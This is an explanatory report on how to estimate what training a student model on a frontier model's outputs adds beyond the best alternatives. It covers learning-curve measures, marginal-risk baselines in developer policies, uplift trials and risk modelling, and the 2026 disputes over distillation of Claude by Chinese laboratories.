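An ability the student lacks and one it merely doesn't show can produce the same score before training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose telling them apart by how the student's loss falls. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on training example $i$ just before the student trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ the trained student's average loss on new examples. Over $n$ training examples, the excess description length is

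$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\big)$$

With logarithms to base 2, this estimates how many bits of generally useful information the student absorbed from the data.

Suppose the loss starts at 3 bits per example and eventually falls to 1. If the first example causes the whole drop, the sum is 2 bits, however many examples follow. That is 0.2 bits per example in a set of 10 and 0.002 in a set of 1,000. If the loss instead falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the student absorbs only about 0.01 bits per example from the first 10, because it has hardly improved by then. Over the full set, it absorbs 1 bit per example. A value per example that falls as the set grows therefore suggests that training is drawing out an ability the student already had, while a rising value suggests that training is teaching it something new.

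One example can be enough when the student only needs to work out which of its abilities to use. The student could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one worked example shows which answer is wanted.

Learning the answer format causes a similar early drop in loss, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that carry the answer. They also preview experiments in which teaching a skill beforehand cut the information needed for a related task by a factor of about 10 to 100. The full results are in a companion paper, and this paper is mostly theory and simplified examples.

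### Can reworked text contain more than its source?

There is a theoretical objection to the idea that rewriting can improve training text. Let $W$ be the facts about a subject, $X$ a textbook on it, and $Y$ a new text made only from the textbook. The data processing inequality says that

$$I(Y; W) \le I(X; W)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. No processing of the textbook can produce a text that says more about the subject than the textbook does. So a student should never learn more from the rewritten version, although several of the experiments above found that it did.

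The teacher may have added knowledge from its own pretraining, in which case $Y$ was not made from $X$ alone. Knowledge from the teacher can't explain the cases where the student improved by training on its own notes.

The better reply is that the inequality doesn't account for the work of extracting information. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but a text that states them saves the reader the calculation. Similarly, rewriting the textbook's sentence about John Tukey as a question and answer does a step for the student that it may not be able to do alone.

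Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this into a measure. They consider every program $P$ that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the structure that a learner with limited computation can find. The other term measures what still looks random to that learner. Both can change when a computer processes the data, even if the process adds no outside information.

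They showed this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. Language models trained to predict the result of 48 steps learned one simple rule almost immediately. They made no progress on another, whose output they could not distinguish from random. On a third, the loss fell slowly for a long time as the models learned more structure. The three rules are almost equally short, and generating each dataset took the same amount of computation.

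The order of information in a text also affects what a model learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position or as the final position followed by the moves. Both versions contain the same information. The version that began with the position was harder to predict, but with enough computation the models learned more structure from it.

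Finzi and colleagues roughly estimate epiplexity as the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which is essentially the sum that Donoway and colleagues calculate. Epiplexity answers the objection in principle, but it doesn't predict which rewritten text will raise a particular test score. Finzi and colleagues stress that the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to a given task. Their measure also allows any program that runs within the time limit, whereas a real student model can learn only what its training procedure finds.

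### What else could have produced the gain?

If the teacher's answers mainly drew out ability the student already had, other data could probably have done the same. A developer without access to the teacher could try a few good human solutions, worked examples in the prompt, or reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. Donoway and colleagues make the related safety point that people with few resources may be able to draw out a latent ability with little data or computation.

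But other data won't always work. Training on 50 human solutions did not make Du and colleagues' student reliable, even though the student had some of the ability. A net gain over one such dataset shows that the teacher's answers worked better than that dataset, but it doesn't show that the student needed them.

If the gain comes from easier wording, the student model may be able to do the rewording itself, starting from human text. If the gain comes from new knowledge, it matters whether people have already written that knowledge down somewhere a developer could find it.

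A researcher can roughly estimate how much of the gain comes from each source by splitting the test questions into those the student could sometimes solve before training and those it never solved. In the invented statistics experiment, training on the teacher's answers gave a net gain of 80 correct answers on 1,000 questions, or 8 points. Suppose that before this training, the student attempts each question 256 times and solves 850 of the questions at least once. If 70 of the 80 extra correct answers come from those 850 questions, most of the net gain probably reflects ability the student already had. The other 10 may reflect new knowledge.

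This works only if the answers are hard to guess. On a four-choice test, a student that guesses at random has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts, so almost every question would seem to be within its existing ability.

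## How does the comparison enter an estimate of risk?

A net gain compares two test scores, whereas marginal risk concerns harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models, which anyone can download and modify, increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search.

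The framework has six steps. The assessor first identifies who might misuse the technology and how, then describes the risk that exists without it, and then the defences already in place. In the fourth step, the assessor looks for evidence that the technology adds to the risk. The last two steps are to assess how easily defenders could respond and to state the uncertainties and assumptions. A comparison with human-written training data contributes mainly to the fourth step. It can't show whether anyone wants to misuse the student model or whether existing defences would stop them.

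Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers and defenders had used automated tools for this for years. They judged the risk considerable for fake intimate images of real people because open models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce, even though photo-editing software had also been around for years. An assessor therefore has to ask how well the same people could do with an existing alternative, not just whether one exists.

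### What developers compare their models with

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. That version compared AI models with sources that don't use AI, such as search engines and textbooks. Anthropic (2026) lists seven further versions up to May 2026, and another took effect in July.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a different baseline. A model crosses one of the policy's thresholds if a well-resourced team could use it for work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline includes AI, but only up to a fixed date. Another threshold, for help to people with basic technical training, has no explicit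 baseline.

The same policy uses "marginal risk analysis" more narrowly than Kapoor and colleagues do, to mean an argument that Anthropic's own systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and one other officer can approve it. Anthropic must also report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, regardless of how its models compare with those of competitors.

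OpenAI made a third kind of comparison before releasing the open model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with open models already available for download and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. They gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to "differential harm", the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies, because a developer can do little about an open model after releasing it.

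To estimate the most that gpt-oss could do in two hazardous fields, Wallace and colleagues trained it further, then tested both this version and the ordinary one. On most tests in one of the fields, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary version, and they concluded that gpt-oss added minimal marginal risk.

The researchers did not give the rival models the same extra training or tools, and acknowledge that this underestimates what the rivals could do. In one set of outside tests, the further-trained gpt-oss was about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, with web browsing. Two other rivals came out too late for those tests. Including them could have reduced the lead over the best existing open model but could not have increased it.

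### The best alternative

The same reasoning applies to training data. Let $A$ be the set of alternatives that a particular person or group has without the teacher model, including leaving the student as it is. Let $s_a$ be the score that alternative $a$ would give, and $s_T$ the score after training on the teacher's outputs. The teacher's increment is

$$I = s_T - \max_{a \in A} s_a$$

Without the teacher, this group's best score is the highest $s_a$. With the teacher, the group can still choose any of the alternatives it had before, so if $I$ is negative it will ignore the teacher's outputs and their contribution is zero.

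In an invented example, a student model scores 40 on a statistics test. It scores 41 after training on a textbook, 52 after training on an open model's outputs and 58 after training on a frontier model's outputs:

| Compared with | Score without the frontier outputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The untouched student | 40 | 18 |
| Training on the textbook | 41 | 17 |
| Training on the open model's outputs | 52 | 6 |

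The increment is 6 points, because a group that can use the open model's outputs has no reason to use the textbook instead. The 17-point difference is a correct net gain over one human-written baseline, but it overstates what the frontier model added for this group by a factor of almost three.

A study from January 2026 found that training on a frontier model's outputs raised an open model's score in a hazardous field, while training on textbook-based data gave no significant gain. This corresponds to the 17-point difference in the example. Training on a textbook can fail even when the book contains the answers, so an assessor can't infer from such a comparison how much other human-written or model-written text would have raised the score.

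Adding an alternative to $A$ can lower the increment but never raise it, so apart from measurement error, a study that tests only one or two alternatives gives an upper limit on the increment. To use that limit, the assessor needs to know who could use those alternatives. A well-funded team might commission solutions from experts and reach 56, which would reduce the frontier model's increment to 2 points. A hobbyist couldn't afford this and would still have an increment of 6.

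Someone who can't train a model gains nothing from having the outputs but could use a trained student model that somebody else publishes. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about open models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Ordinary users don't need to modify a model if a better-resourced group modifies it and releases the result.

The alternatives also include using another model directly. If the open model in the example scores 60 by itself, anyone who can run it has no need for a student that scores 58. People can also train on a combination of sources, such as the textbook and the open model's outputs. A fair comparison allows combinations on both sides, since the frontier model's outputs may also work better when mixed with other text.

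With the 3.4-point error margin from the earlier statistics example, the increment would be between 2.6 and 9.4 points. Unlike an ordinary net gain, this estimate compares the teacher with the best of several alternatives. As with checkpoints, the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so the teacher's increment will look too small unless the researcher chooses the best alternative on a separate set of questions.

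### When every increment is small

Suppose two companies each sell access to a frontier model, and training on either model's outputs raises the student's score to 58. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds nothing, because the other model's outputs are just as good. Without either model, however, the best available score would be 52, so the two models together add 6 points.

Suppose five successive releases each raise the best available score by 2 points, taking it from 52 to 62 in total. An assessor who compares each release only with the one before will report five small increments, whereas comparing the last release with a fixed baseline of 52 would show the full 10-point gain. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound across open releases even when each looks acceptable, and they recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

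The paper's own framework partly depends on a moving baseline, the abilities of the best closed models. It calls for the most intensive testing when an open model surpasses them, and for lighter measures when it is well below them. As closed models improve, an open model whose abilities stay the same could therefore qualify for lighter measures, although it would be no less capable of causing harm.

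A fixed baseline such as Anthropic's "best AI models as of 2023" avoids this problem, but it is less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model. If an equally capable model is already available for download, withholding another one prevents little harm. The fixed baseline is more useful for deciding how much protection society needs, because defenders face the whole increase in risk since 2023, whichever company caused it.

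Anthropic faced both questions when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The earlier policy committed it to keeping its own models' absolute risk acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, so it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The argument may be right, but each company can use it to justify continuing, which is why the requirement to report absolute risk matters.

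### From a model's score to what people can do

A student that scores 58 instead of 52 doesn't necessarily make people succeed 6 percentage points more often. Suppose someone uses it for a statistics project with ten steps, where a mistake in any step ruins the result. If the student gets each step right with a probability equal to its test score, and the user can't recognise mistakes, the chance of finishing correctly is

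$$0.52^{10} \approx 0.0014 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.58^{10} \approx 0.0043$$

The better student triples the chance of success, but only from 0.14% to 0.43%.

A user who can recognise a wrong step and ask again is much more likely to finish with either student. With up to five independent attempts at each step, the chance of finishing is about 77% with the weaker student and 88% with the stronger one, so the same 6-point difference on the test now raises the user's chance by more than 10 percentage points. If the project also requires fieldwork that only one person in 20 manages to do, the chances fall to about 3.9% and 4.4%, and the difference shrinks to about half a percentage point.

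A risk estimate therefore has to combine the test score with information about the users, their skills and the obstacles a model can't remove. The most direct way to get this information is an uplift trial, which compares people who have AI help with people who have only other resources.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe a design for such trials with non-experts. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Applied to a harmless task such as planning a statistics course, it would have three groups:

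| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Plans with public tools, including a search engine | Revises the plan with the model |
| Control | Plans with public tools | Does not take part |
| Treatment | Plans with the model | Does not take part |

The researchers compare the treatment group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups to see whether the model helps people create a plan. They compare the crossover group's two versions to see whether the model helps people improve an existing plan. Because nobody revises a plan without the model, some of the improvement between versions could come from having another day to work on it.

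The control group also determines which increment the trial measures. A control group with a search engine but no AI model is closer to the textbook baseline than to the best alternative. If its members could have downloaded an open model, the trial will overstate what the new model adds.

Gupta and colleagues found that models sometimes gave instructions that experts rated as highly as an expert's own, but they confirmed a material improvement over public tools in only one of four fields. A model can apparently give expert-level instructions without making people measurably more capable than a search engine does.

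### A trial with 153 people

Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial in February 2026 in which 153 novices worked with either AI help or the internet alone. The success rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% with only the internet.

Without the control group, one might have credited the AI with every success in the AI group. But the trial is too small to show that AI made no difference. If the groups were nearly equal in size, the percentages correspond to about four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without it. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, give or take roughly 7.5, so AI help could have reduced the success rate considerably or almost doubled it.

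With groups of this size, a trial would detect a true doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% only about a quarter of the time. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Small test sets have the same problem, but recruiting several hundred more people costs far more than adding several hundred questions to a test.

Measuring a teacher model's increment in this way would be harder still. One group would use a student trained on the frontier model's outputs, and the other a student trained on the best alternative. If the groups' true success rates were 36% and 30%, the trial would need about 960 people per group.

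Graders can get more information from each participant by scoring the parts of a task separately. Gupta and colleagues had experts rate the accuracy and completeness of each element of a plan on 11-point scales, and estimate its chance of success. Such ratings can reveal progress even when nobody finishes the task. But they measure how good experts think a plan is, and a better plan doesn't always lead to success.

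### Putting the numbers into a risk model

Assessors usually have test scores and few or no trials, so they need another way to connect a score to harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do this with expert judgement. Their models break a misuse scenario into four quantities, which in simplified form give the expected harm per year as

$$R = n \times k \times p \times d$$

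Here $n$ is the number of people or groups who try, $k$ is the number of attempts each makes per year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $d$ is the damage from each success. If an attempt involves several steps, $p$ is the product of several probabilities.

The researchers first choose representative scenarios and divide them into quantities to estimate. They then estimate each quantity for people who use little or no AI, using historical records where possible. Next they choose indicators of what AI can do. These could include uplift trials, but Murray and colleagues used benchmarks because trials are expensive and their results become outdated as models change.

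Experts link the benchmark to the scenario. For each of about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, they estimate how likely someone is to succeed at a given step of the scenario using a model that can solve that task but nothing harder. They give a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range, then discuss their answers and revise them. Finally, a computer draws values from the experts' ranges many times and calculates the total harm for each draw, a procedure known as Monte Carlo simulation. The result is a range of possible harms instead of a single number.

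For a harmless example, suppose 200 pupils each try five times a year to hand in statistics homework written by a model. Each accepted piece costs the pupil two hours of practice. Experts estimate that 10% of attempts would succeed by copying from books without AI, 30% with the student model that scores 52 and 36% with the one that scores 58:

| What pupils can use | Chance of success | Hours of practice lost per year |
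|---|---|---|
| Books, no AI | 10% | 200 |
| Student trained on the open model's outputs | 30% | 600 |
| Student trained on the frontier model's outputs | 36% | 720 |

Murray and colleagues use "marginal risk" for the risk that AI adds to a baseline without AI, which here is 520 hours. To find the frontier model's own contribution, which here is 120 hours, the assessor has to run the calculation twice, once with the best alternative and once with the frontier outputs.

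The number of people who try can matter as much as their chance of success. If another 50 pupils use the student model because it is better, the loss rises to 900 hours and the frontier model's contribution to 300. A test score doesn't directly measure this effect. Murray and colleagues ask experts to consider how AI changes the number of people and attempts, but they acknowledge that their model doesn't capture the link between a higher chance of success and more people trying.

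The assessor should also calculate the difference separately for each expert. Suppose one expert thinks the two students would succeed in 20% and 25% of attempts, and another thinks 40% and 48%. The experts expect very different success rates, but both think the better student adds only 5 to 8 percentage points. If the simulation took the two estimates from different experts, the difference could range from −15 to +28 points. Murray and colleagues prevent this by drawing all the values in each run from a single expert.

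They also checked whether experts would notice errors in the baseline. They sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probability estimates, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in a field with a lot of historical data. A baseline for a rare event would be much harder to check.

Relying on expert judgement is a particular weakness when the increment is small. Only about five tasks describe the whole range of ability, so scores of 52 and 58 may fall between the same two tasks. The estimated difference then comes mostly from interpolating between two expert guesses. Murray and colleagues also warn that their method probably underestimates total risk when rare events could cause extremely large losses, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

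### Few assessments measure the baseline

Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They stress that these six can't show by themselves that open models increased the risk, though they aren't necessarily wrong. Two years later, Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

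Even studies that have a baseline can be hard to compare. Gupta and colleagues note that evaluations in their field differ in their baselines, who counts as a non-expert, how graders score the work and what size of effect would matter. A model that scores 10 points above a search engine could have a very different level of ability from one that scores 10 points above last year's best model.

Leaving a baseline untested can lead an assessor to overestimate or underestimate what a model's outputs add. In the invented example, an assessor who tests only the untouched student will credit the frontier model's outputs with 18 points instead of 6. An assessor who tests nothing and assumes that a student could learn just as much from the textbook will conclude that the outputs add nothing. If the open model didn't exist, that assessor would miss an increment of 17 points.

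## What else could a developer have trained on, and what do known cases show?

Developers who can't train a student model on a frontier model's outputs can instead train it on an open model's answers, pay experts to write answers, let the student look up information while it answers, or train it on tasks that a program can check. The better these substitutes work, the less the frontier model's outputs add.

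### Open models as teachers

Anyone can download an open model, so the main cost is the computing power to generate its answers. DeepSeek's R1, itself an open model, shows how well this can work. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's answers, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists the resulting scores, in percent. (Epoch is a research organisation that tracks progress in AI.)

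| Model | Parameters in use per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student came fairly close to R1 on all three tests, but the smallest did so only on MATH. By Epoch's figures, about 4 billion tokens are enough for this kind of training. Epoch also estimated that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH, a difference it finds suspicious. It thinks a several-fold saving is plausible for broad ability but calls the evidence weak. The comparison has no human-written baseline, so it can't be used to measure the net gain from model-written data.

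An open teacher can also supply more than text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the teacher computes the probability $q$ that it would have given each token. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\Big]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the student's own probability. The loss is large when the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely, so the student gets feedback on its own mistakes. This requires the teacher's probabilities, which a developer can compute with a downloaded model but usually can't get from a closed one. Nathan Lambert, whose lecture on synthetic data came up earlier, observes that post-training increasingly depends on a version with several teachers. The remark comes from Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance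 uplift it gives* (2026), a short piece from August.

The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Lambert says that OpenThoughts and Olmo, two projects that publish their full training recipes, have found it very hard to update those recipes to use the strongest models as teachers. The best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model. An open model could therefore score below frontier models on every test and still be an equally good source of training text, except for skills it lacks altogether.

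### Hired experts

Companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor pay specialists to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and AI developers buy the results. The price limits how much a developer can buy. Lambert puts typical SFT datasets at around a million prompts. At the $1.30 per example that Banerjee and colleagues assumed for crowdworkers, a million answers would cost $1.3 million. If each answer instead took a physicist two hours at $100 an hour, they would cost $200 million.

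The evidence on quality is mixed. In 2025, Du and colleagues saw almost no improvement from 50 detailed solutions by former competitors, while Perczel and colleagues trained two chatbots on transcripts of real lessons and made them behave more like tutors. Ashok and May's results suggest that a few human examples can help a lot when the rest of the data is model-written, so a developer could buy a small expert set and have an open model write the rest.

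Experts may also be more useful for writing problems than solutions, because the student can attempt a problem hundreds of times, while a solution gives it only one text to imitate. Lambert says getting good prompts is now often the hardest part of building a dataset, especially prompts with an environment where the student can later practise.

### Looking things up

Document lookup requires no training. In Lin and colleagues' 2025 experiments, giving the student the right document worked about as well as, or better than, the best training on the documents. However, a real search won't always find the right document.

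Lookup takes computation every time someone asks a question, because the model has to read the passages again. Yang and colleagues trained their student on 910 million tokens, counting both passes. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading one, so the student could read about 2.7 billion tokens of retrieved text with the same computation. At 5,000 tokens per question, that is enough for about 550,000 questions, and including the computation GPT-4 used to write the training text would raise that number. A developer who expects fewer questions would use less computation with lookup than with training.

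But lookup mainly supplies facts, so it is a poor substitute for training in skills such as carrying out long tasks. A student with a programming manual in its prompt can look up what a command does but may still lose track of a task that takes 50 steps.

### Practice on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning needs only problems and a way to check the answers, not written solutions. On most of Guo and colleagues' tests in 2025, it raised the student's score much more than imitating human solutions did. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Lambert points out in his newsletter, Interconnects, that most of this computation goes to generating the student's attempts, and that another model can't write those attempts for the student.

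The method also fails if the student never succeeds, because it has no successes to learn from. Suppose a student solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. With eight attempts at each problem, it will solve fewer than 1% of the problems at least once. If some SFT first raises its success rate to one in 20, it will solve about a third of them at least once. That first improvement could come from a frontier model's answers, but it might also come from an open model's answers, a few expert solutions, or many more attempts.

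DeepSeek skipped this first step when it trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, from a pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone. The process was less efficient than starting from written reasoning, and the results were a little odd, but it worked in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. For tutoring or essay writing, the developer would need a judge model, whose biases would affect the training.

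### A baseline that moves every few months

The best available substitute improves whenever someone releases a better open model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points.

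Suppose an assessor tests a closed model on the day of its release and finds that its outputs raise a student's score by 6 points more than the best open teacher's. If open models lag closed ones by about four months, the increment from the same outputs may be close to zero once that time has passed, so an estimate of the increment needs a date. By the time an open model of similar ability exists, the closed model's developer will probably have released a better one, whose outputs could have an increment of their own.

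Four months is the average lag, but Kimi K2.6, an open model that scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index (151.6 against 150.0), came out more than eight months after it. The lag also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, gives autumn 2026 figures of about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly and six to seven months for cybersecurity. An assessor who used the four-month average for cybersecurity would expect open models to catch up sooner than they do.

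Public benchmarks may make the lag look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that they underestimate it by almost a factor of two compared with private benchmarks. The analysis uses imperfect data, and the private results could exaggerate the lag because testers often run open models through outside companies that may not run them at full quality.

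A time lag also doesn't show how far ahead the frontier is in capability. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated the lag on a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model that was 3.4 months older. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A developer who used GLM-5.2 as a teacher would therefore have had a teacher 9 points below the best closed model, even though the measured lag was only 3.4 months.

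Some of the progress in open models may come from closed ones. Anthropic has accused several of the companies behind the leading open models of training on Claude's outputs. If the accusation is right and those outputs improved the open models, an open teacher passes on some of what it learned from Claude, and open models would lag further behind closed ones if nobody had trained on closed models. A single developer can take the open models as given and conclude that a closed teacher adds little. A government that wants to know what closed models have contributed to all the others can't do the same, because that would leave out any contribution they made to the open models.

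### Sixteen million exchanges

The best-known accusation is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had conducted over 16 million exchanges with Claude and used them without permission to improve their own models.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers by a rubric, and alternatives to politically sensitive answers |
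| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding over many steps and tool use |

Liu (2026) reports in the CNN article *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of much the same thing earlier that month. In a memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI attributed DeepSeek's rapid progress to free-riding on American laboratories.

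Later counts were much larger. In June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026). By September, its figure was more than 151 million for May to July, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The periods overlap, so the two figures can't be added. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound".

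The number of exchanges may differ from the number of training examples, because a laboratory might discard many answers, use some only to grade its own model's work, and train on the rest several times. Anthropic could count the exchanges but couldn't observe what the laboratories did with them, and it published no scores for any model trained on them.

### Did the outputs make much difference?

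Anthropic says that distillation saves competitors time and money, and argues that these laboratories' apparently rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Its main evidence that the laboratories valued Claude's outputs is the volume of exchanges. It also reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently expected the new model to be a better teacher, or at least worth trying, but the switch doesn't show how much MiniMax's own model improved.

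According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA went further in a joint advisory in September. They argued that distillation is the core of the accused companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it, and they based this conclusion largely on the scale of the distillation. But scale only shows how much text the companies collected, and a company may collect a lot simply because it is cheap.

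The claim also fits Anthropic's policy goals. The company supports export controls on advanced chips, and it argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. That is a good reason to ask for more evidence than exchange counts, though it doesn't make the claim wrong.

Lambert is more sceptical. In Interconnects on the day of the accusation, he estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. This much text could meaningfully improve a model, since the SFT dataset for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had only 20 billion tokens. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect.

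That last conclusion is weaker than it looks. By the same assumption, DeepSeek's exchanges contained roughly 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, and Epoch thinks about 4 billion is enough to distil R1. Hu and colleagues got very large gains from only 920 examples, but their student had no reasoning training. DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model, so it had much less to gain from a small dataset. Lambert calls quantity a crude measure, because researchers often find that adding a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly makes a student worse.

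By August, Lambert was more specific: he thought distillation helps most when a developer moves into a new subject, where a frontier model's answers can provide the first SFT dataset. His example is CritPt, a set of physics research problems on which American laboratories are far ahead. After training on that dataset, the developer still has to generate and filter more data and do a great deal of reinforcement learning. As reinforcement learning contributes more of the final performance, imitating a teacher contributes less of it.

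He also argues that Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to have helped train GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so their performance can't be credited to it, although earlier Claude models could have helped. He relies on experience of training models and doesn't give scores for models trained with and without a frontier teacher. Like Anthropic, he has a stake in the question, since he builds open models.

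Epoch AI's view is between Anthropic's and Lambert's. It notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind the GLM models) combined. Epoch guesses that distillation makes up for part of a tenfold disadvantage but not all of it. A several-fold saving would be a large benefit and support Anthropic's claim about cost. But Epoch agrees with Lambert that the laboratories still need to do their own reinforcement learning.

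### Can the copy match the original?

The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes an April memorandum in which the White House made a different claim. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

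Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this was no longer consistently true. His main example was GLM-5.1, an open model that some people allege Zhipu distilled from Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on many public benchmarks, though on the memorandum's account those results could be selective. But it also beat Opus 4.6 on a private test of ten tasks, in which models had to find software flaws already known to Lebovic's team. The flaws weren't public, so Zhipu could hardly have trained its model to pass that test.

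The private test is a good response to the charge of selective benchmarks, but it has only ten tasks. If each model passed or failed each task once, two models scoring around 50% would have to differ by about 40 points for the difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison. Lebovic acknowledges that the tasks don't represent the models' full range of abilities, and that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM-5.1.

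On Epoch AI's broader index, GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 and Opus 4.6 scored 155.3, but their uncertainty ranges overlap. Kratsios may therefore be right about overall performance and Lebovic about one kind of task. A student model can also surpass its teacher. Interconnects gives the example of a Claude Sonnet model that was once ahead of the larger Opus line. Lambert thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

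Neither argument shows what distillation contributed. If Zhipu never trained on Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1 is not evidence about distilled models. If it did, the model's success on the private test could still have come from Zhipu's own reinforcement learning. Comparing a distilled model with its teacher doesn't measure what it gained from distillation, because it may have gained a lot and still fall short of the teacher, or gained nothing and still beat it.

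### Why these cases give no net gain

No laboratory involved has published a score for the same model trained on other data instead. All the available comparisons include other possible causes. MiniMax's new model may be better than its last one because it had more computing power, more data and better reinforcement learning, as well as Claude's outputs. Comparing the new model with Claude shows only how far apart the two are.

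The steady lag of open models doesn't show how much distillation helped them either. Without distillation, the lag might have grown from three months to a year, or it might have stayed the same.

A laboratory could answer the question by repeating its post-training from the same pretrained model, without repeating the expensive pretraining. Suppose it trains one copy on a frontier model's answers, another on an open model's answers to the same prompts, and a third on human-written answers. All three then get the same reinforcement learning. With invented scores on a programming test, the result might be:

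| Stage | Frontier model's answers | Open model's answers | Human-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 48 | 42 | 37 |
| After reinforcement learning | 67 | 65 | 63 |

The net gain over human-written answers falls from 11 points to 4, and the frontier model's lead over the open teacher falls from 6 to 2. Lambert's argument predicts this pattern. Reinforcement learning could instead widen these gaps if the frontier model's answers let the student solve problems that the other two copies never solve.

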